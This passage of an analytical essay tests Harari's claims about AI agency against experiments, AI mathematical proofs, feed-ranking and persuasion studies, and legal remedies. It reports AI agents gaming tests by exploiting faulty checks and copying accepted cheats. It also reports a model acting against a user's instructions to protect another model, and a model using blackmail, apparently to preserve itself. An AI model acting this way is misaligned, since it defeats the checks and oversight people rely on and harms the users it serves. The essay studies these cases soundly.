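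In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop all agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

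Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that cheated in every round. Agents could see the code of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in the networks with warnings and 30 per cent in those without.

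The cheating is good evidence for Harari's picture of the network, because it spread from program to program with no person relaying it. It also shows that testing one system alone may reveal little about how it will act among others. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems, and ran about four-fifths of the agents on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so they had not adopted cheating as a lasting aim.

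Some agents cheated with no example to copy, and Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. People had given the agents two conflicting instructions, and many agents followed the wrong one.

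The cheating was a choice of means, but it also shows a problem with the distinction between means and goals. A person who forbids a method wants the result without that method, so an agent that uses it anyway is no longer pursuing quite what the person asked for, even though it has not invented a goal of its own. As systems take on longer tasks with more rules, many failures will probably involve both means and goals in this way.

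In a set of case studies, Anthropic describes a model that "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for instance to protect another model. This is the nearest thing to evidence of independent goals, though the motive is inferred from what the model did. Such cases make it reasonable to worry that AI systems will set their own goals, but they do not show how often systems in ordinary use do so.

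### New ideas

Harari also says that AI creates ideas. Reviewing *Nexus* in the Guardian in 2024, Steven Poole objected that no chatbot had yet created a new one. That objection is now out of date, because on 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such operator has at least one line whose points all stay on that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. Let *T* be a bounded operator, one that never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor, on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space *H*. Must there be a closed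 subspace *M*, other than {0} and *H* itself, such that *T* sends every point of *M* into *M*?

In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no for Banach spaces, a broader class, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a positive answer in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found. *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (November 2026) still describes the problem as open.

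Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) outlines the method. The construction starts with nilpotent operators, which send every vector to zero when applied enough times, extends them over larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and takes the limit. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier question, about subspaces that are invariant under every operator that commutes with a given one. OpenAI's construction separates its blocks with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude joined copies of the same block through small perturbations.

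Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, then worked with Claude on the wording. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof, ran it through three proof checkers and confirmed that it answers the question about Hilbert spaces (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

Joining the blocks in this way was a new idea, and it came from the model. Claude built on someone else's work, but so do nearly all mathematicians. The goal came from people, who had already posed the problem and decided that it mattered. Harari's claim that AI can create ideas is therefore correct, and the proof is the strongest evidence that AI decides the means. It is not evidence either way about whether AI sets its own goals. OpenAI's answer to another old question, the separable quotient problem, is the same kind of evidence. *A description of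 the space with no separable quotient presented by OpenAI* (2026) calls it "a remarkable solution".

Some announced AI discoveries were not new. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. A model trained on a large literature can reproduce a forgotten result that its makers have never seen. This is much less likely with the invariant subspace problem, because specialists had been looking for an answer for decades.

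In biology, it can be harder to tell who had the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system adapted for gene editing. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

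People can guide such a search without naming the answer by choosing the databases, describing what an interesting pattern would look like, and picking one promising lead from hundreds of dull ones. If Anthropic's biologists did all of this, the agents contributed speed and persistence but not the idea. The idea was largely the agents' if they chose what to look for and recognised the system as unusual. The prompts and logs could show which is closer to the truth. Without them, the case supports "decides the means" only for the mechanics of searching, and it does not support "sets its own goals".

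### How alien the systems are

Harari also calls AI "alien", meaning that it handles information in a fundamentally different way from humans. This is separate from the claim that AI makes decisions by itself, because a system could have either trait without the other.

The way language models are trained counts against the claim, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up human habits from it. Based on classic conformity experiments, Vaid expected agents to respond to a group's approval much as people do, and they did. Even behaviour that looks like a survival instinct may have a human source. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes Claude's use of blackmail in an earlier test to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself.

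Tests of vision show that the pattern of the models' abilities is much less human. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models tried 2,876 visual items three times each, and all eight failed 461 of the items every time. Counting was the worst category, with 61.8 per cent of its items unsolved by any model. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses CAPTCHA-style interactive spatial puzzles. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Both models clicked and dragged accurately, but they often misjudged depth and sometimes misread the results of their own moves.

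A person who can solve a famous mathematics problem can normally also count the objects in a picture, but it is risky to assume that an AI system that does the hard task well can do the easy one. An official who trusts a program with a complicated tax case, for example, could be badly wrong to expect it to read a scanned form. Still, uneven ability is weak evidence of a fundamentally different way of thinking. Pocket calculators have had uneven abilities for decades, and the models' trouble with pictures may reflect how developers feed images to them more than how they reason.

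Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence for "alien". The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Novaknown, the formal proof is 17.4 million lines long. By the end of November 2026, six proof checkers had accepted it and no human had read it. Mathematicians could know that the result was true without being able to explain why. Harari fears the same in banks and courts, where people would have to live with decisions they could not understand. But what these systems produce is not always incomprehensible. Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem is five pages long, and a specialist can check it line by line.

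## What AI could do to democracy and to human control

AI systems could harm democracy without having goals of their own, and Harari thinks they have already harmed it. In 2024 he told Gardels that American democracy was in danger because social media algorithms had "fragmented our societies". For engagement ranking to do this, it would have to show people more outrage than they would otherwise see, and the outrage would then have to make them treat political opponents as enemies. Researchers have much better evidence for the first step than for the second.

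### Outrage in the feed

William Brady and colleagues tested the first step on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by expected engagement, one put the newest first, and one limited the reach of the most prolific and toxic posters. Compared with the newest-first feed, engagement ranking raised the amount of moral outrage and political content in users' feeds by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. It also led users to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but it did not change how they posted, liked or shared.

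Other researchers have found much the same on a larger platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and found that it amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side. 404 Media (2026) described a newer study of X (formerly Twitter) in which the algorithm learned what users hated and showed them more of it.

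The second step is harder to confirm. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University. Iyer (2023) adds in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook the change cut uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Users' hostility to the other party did not fall detectably in this experiment or in two related ones, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

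The project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited their independence. Meta also changed its ranking during the feed experiment, so the control group did not use the ordinary Facebook feed the whole time.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, ran an experiment on X without the company's help. They gave 1,256 users a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer such posts rated it 2.1 points warmer than their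 control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. But they selected posts for hostility rather than engagement, and in their data hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. The experiment therefore shows that seeing hostile posts makes people more hostile, but not how much engagement ranking contributes.

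The largest of the newer experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months on Facebook, X and Reddit. It assigned 9,386 users either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100, but did not change support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a company could make its feed less divisive without losing much business.

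*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching off the ranking in 2020 had so little effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who moved from newest-first to ranked became more conservative on several issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved the other way did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they switched to newest-first. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

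Engagement ranking can therefore spread outrage and shift opinions, but changing the feed moved hostility by two or three points at most, which is far from fragmenting a society. Harari can fairly reply that an experiment on a few thousand people doesn't change everyone else's feed, or the politicians and newspapers that have learned to write for the ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its feed for everyone. Still, American partisan hostility has been rising for decades, since well before ranked feeds existed. Harari himself also gives another cause. He told Gardels that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, built his career by breaking the nation into hostile tribes, something politicians did long before they had algorithms.

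### Machines that persuade

A social media feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, but a chatbot can hold a conversation. In his 2024 essay, Harari predicted that chatbots would build "fake intimacy" with millions of people and use it to influence their votes. One of his examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the app Replika, and Sarai had praised his plan. Harari acknowledges that Chail thought of the plan himself and apparently had mental difficulties beforehand, so the case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone in a plan they already have, but not that it can change their mind.

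Experiments on ordinary political opinions give a better idea of how persuasive chatbots are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured participants' agreement with the position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

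Intimacy did not explain these results. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, and techniques that appeal to people's moral values or draw out their experiences worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Harari's claim that machines can change political opinions by talking has strong support. But he is worried about companions that people talk to for months, and the conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, which is too short for people to become attached to a machine.

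Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them, it was still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

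AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

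Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could change people's preferences about candidates, rather than issues, during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Talking with a model that supported one of the leading candidates shifted preferences by more than campaign videos typically do.

All these figures describe people who agreed to take part in a study, so they don't directly measure the effect on an election. Suppose that one voter in ten has such a conversation a month before polling day, and that it moves each of them by the 13 points AI achieved against the debaters. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, average opinion across the electorate would have moved by about half a point by polling day. That could matter in a very close race, but rival campaigns would use the same technology, and people often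 change their opinion on one policy without changing their vote.

In both of Hackenburg's studies, people also decided what the AI would argue for, so the danger looks less like a takeover by AI and more like a new advantage for whoever instructs it. Many people may be able to gain that advantage. Hackenburg and Tappin's team had a small, freely available model generate several replies and send the one that a second model judged most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading AI company's cooperation.

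### Dictators and the Silicon Curtain

Dictators have a reason to want AI, since a central AI might cope with the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Harari called this idea "Leninist AI" and presented it to Gardels as a prominent hypothesis. He also gave its main weakness, which is that a central AI would still make mistakes, and a dictatorship would have no courts, press or elections to correct them.

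The hypothesis is also weak because Soviet planners suffered from false information as well as too much of it. Factory managers who missed their targets had good reasons to lie, and a faster processor in the capital would receive the same false figures. Sensors and cameras could replace some of the managers' reports, but officials would still be afraid to tell the dictator that his policy had failed.

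AI could also threaten dictators. Harari points out that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution. An AI that filtered a ruler's information and drafted his orders would be in a similar position to those subordinates. Harari thinks it could easily manipulate a paranoid autocrat, since it would have to influence only one person. He advises autocrats not to rush to embrace AI.

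Unlike a treacherous general, who wants the throne, an agent in Harari's sense need not want anything, so his warning is more convincing if a person supplies the motive. A security chief who controlled the ruler's AI adviser could decide what the ruler believed, much as court eunuchs once did. Democracies are safer only while their institutions get advice from different sources. If ministries, courts and newspapers all relied on the same model, one person with access to it could influence them all, even if the network still looked distributed.

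Harari predicts a Silicon Curtain between states, with rival powers building separate digital worlds that have their own software, data and rules. He told Gardels that countries divided this way, as in the Cold War, would find it very difficult to act together on climate change or AI. Poole replied in his review that this is just geopolitics. He is right that the curtain gives us little evidence about whether AI is an agent. Governments decide which foreign apps to block and which chips to stop exporting, and they would have similar reasons if AI were only a powerful tool. But ordinary geopolitics can be dangerous, as the nuclear arms race was, and Poole's objection does not refute Harari's point about cooperation.

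### AI bureaucrats and the missing plug

Harari's most original argument about control is that AI bureaucrats can gain power inside the banks, media and armies that people have already built. He compared them to the best corporate tax lawyer in America. In the savannah, he told Gardels, she would be weaker than any lion, but inside the American legal system she is more powerful than all the lions in the world because she knows how to use it. At the time he also described AI systems as "idiots" outside a narrow field. That description is out of date, but his argument never depended on it, and a system with broader abilities could fill more posts.

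The lawyer is a good example because her power comes from the institution and is kept in check. Her client can dismiss her, a judge can rule against her, and a bar association can strike her off. An AI bureaucrat becomes dangerous when it gets the lawyer's position without those limits.

The hardest case Harari discussed with Gardels was Israel's use of AI in Gaza. He said everyone he had spoken to agreed that AI had greatly sped up the choice of targets, but they disagreed about who was giving the orders. Some said officers bombed what the AI selected with very little checking. Others said analysts examined each proposal thoroughly before anyone fired. Harari did not know which to believe and thought practice had probably varied during the war. In both accounts a person approves the strike, but they differ on whether that person had enough time, information and freedom to refuse, which an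 army's organisation chart does not show.

Harari thinks people could switch off the AI bureaucrats only on a small scale, such as by stopping one program that tried to launch missiles. Once billions of systems run hospitals, schools and armies, he says, nobody can shut them all down, just as nobody could stop the Industrial Revolution.

The comparison with industry also counts against Harari's argument. Nobody switched off industry, but governments did remove particular harms, such as lead in petrol and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although this took years and required substitutes. A hospital could likewise withdraw one faulty scheduling program and keep treating patients, provided that it still had staff who could do the work or another program to replace it. So Harari's argument is strongest as a warning about dependence. If the hospital has dismissed everyone who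 knew how to make the schedule, its managers may be legally free to turn the program off but unable to do so in practice.

### Can the less intelligent stay in control?

In his October 2026 conversation with Maria Ressa, which The Nerve published, Harari argued much more broadly that there is no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens do not control humans, and he expects the gap between humans and AI to be at least as wide.

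Harari's account of the atom bomb, in which physicists take orders from ideologues, contradicts this. The ideologues don't need to be cleverer than the physicists, because they control the money, the police and the story that keeps everyone else working. His emperors are another counterexample, since many presumably ruled generals who were cleverer than they were.

Harari could reply that ideologues are more intelligent in the way that matters, because they are better at persuading people, and that AI is now overtaking people at this. But then "intelligent" comes close to meaning "good at getting control", and the claim is true by definition. His better reply is that physicists and ideologues are both human and differ far less than a human and a chicken do, so a rule that fails for small gaps might still hold for very large ones.

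Even so, the comparison with chickens is a poor guide. People currently build AI systems, choose what they learn and decide what they can access, and chickens never did any of this with humans. People could lose some of these advantages if AI systems take over the design of their successors. That is a good reason to worry, but it concerns who controls the design process, and the comparison with chickens does not strengthen it. Harari also told Ressa that "right now, we are still in control". AI systems have already solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so his view implies that superior ability at a very hard task is not enough to escape human control.

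### Remedies and the law

Harari told Gardels that people who expect safety mechanisms and regulations to deal with AI have misunderstood what they are facing. Yet most of his remedies are regulations. The clearest is a ban on "counterfeit humans", bots that pose as people. Harari argues that someone who debates politics with such a bot wastes time on an opponent they cannot persuade and reveals things that help the bot argue better. He would let AI join conversations as long as it identified itself, and he thinks freedom of speech belongs to humans, not bots.

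Legislators have already passed disclosure laws that are close to what Harari wants. Since 2019 California has banned the use of an undisclosed bot to deceive someone online in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026 it has also required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user might think otherwise. The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, applying from 2 August 2026, that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. These laws will not deter a foreign intelligence service from hiding its bots.

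Disclosure may also do less than Harari hopes. If AI persuades people mainly by producing a lot of facts very quickly, it can still do so when it is labeled as AI. In the 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short replies at human speed. This suggests a different rule, in which platforms limit the length and speed of political bots' replies, although a slow bot could still talk to a million voters at once, unlike a debater.

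Harari's second remedy is to deny AI systems legal personhood. At Davos he pointed out that corporations, rivers and even gods already have this status in some countries. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) quotes him asking what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as persons and they began running millions of corporations. On *The Economist*'s podcast *Insider* in August 2026, he added that AI, unlike animals, could argue for its own rights and would manipulate the debate about them. He wants people to resist AI personhood now, before they grow attached to AI.

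Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Harari's worry about other jurisdictions still applies, because a company registered in one American state can usually do business in the rest, so one permissive state could be enough. Refusing personhood also leaves open a simpler route, in which an AI makes every decision in an ordinary company and a human director signs whatever it produces. Courts could then at least hold the director responsible, which is the best argument for Harari's position.

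His third remedy is to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told Ressa that he does not want to halt AI altogether and would rather see existing systems used well in medicine and transport. This remedy fits his argument about chickens and humans better than his argument about bureaucrats. Existing systems can already refuse loans, rank posts and select targets, so ending the race would do almost nothing to prevent the takeover from within.

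Harari relies on stronger self-correcting mechanisms to counter that danger, and Poole objected that his advice amounts to carrying on as liberal democracies. Poole has a point, since democracies are already supposed to have courts, elections and a free press, but these have not been enough to correct social media. Brady says in Northwestern University's account that researchers could not settle the debate about feeds for years because they did not control the algorithms they were studying. Brady needed an open network to run his experiment, and Piccardi and Stray had to go through users' browsers. A law giving independent researchers access to the large platforms' ranking systems would be a new self-correcting mechanism and would let them test Harari's claim about fragmented societies on the feeds most people use.
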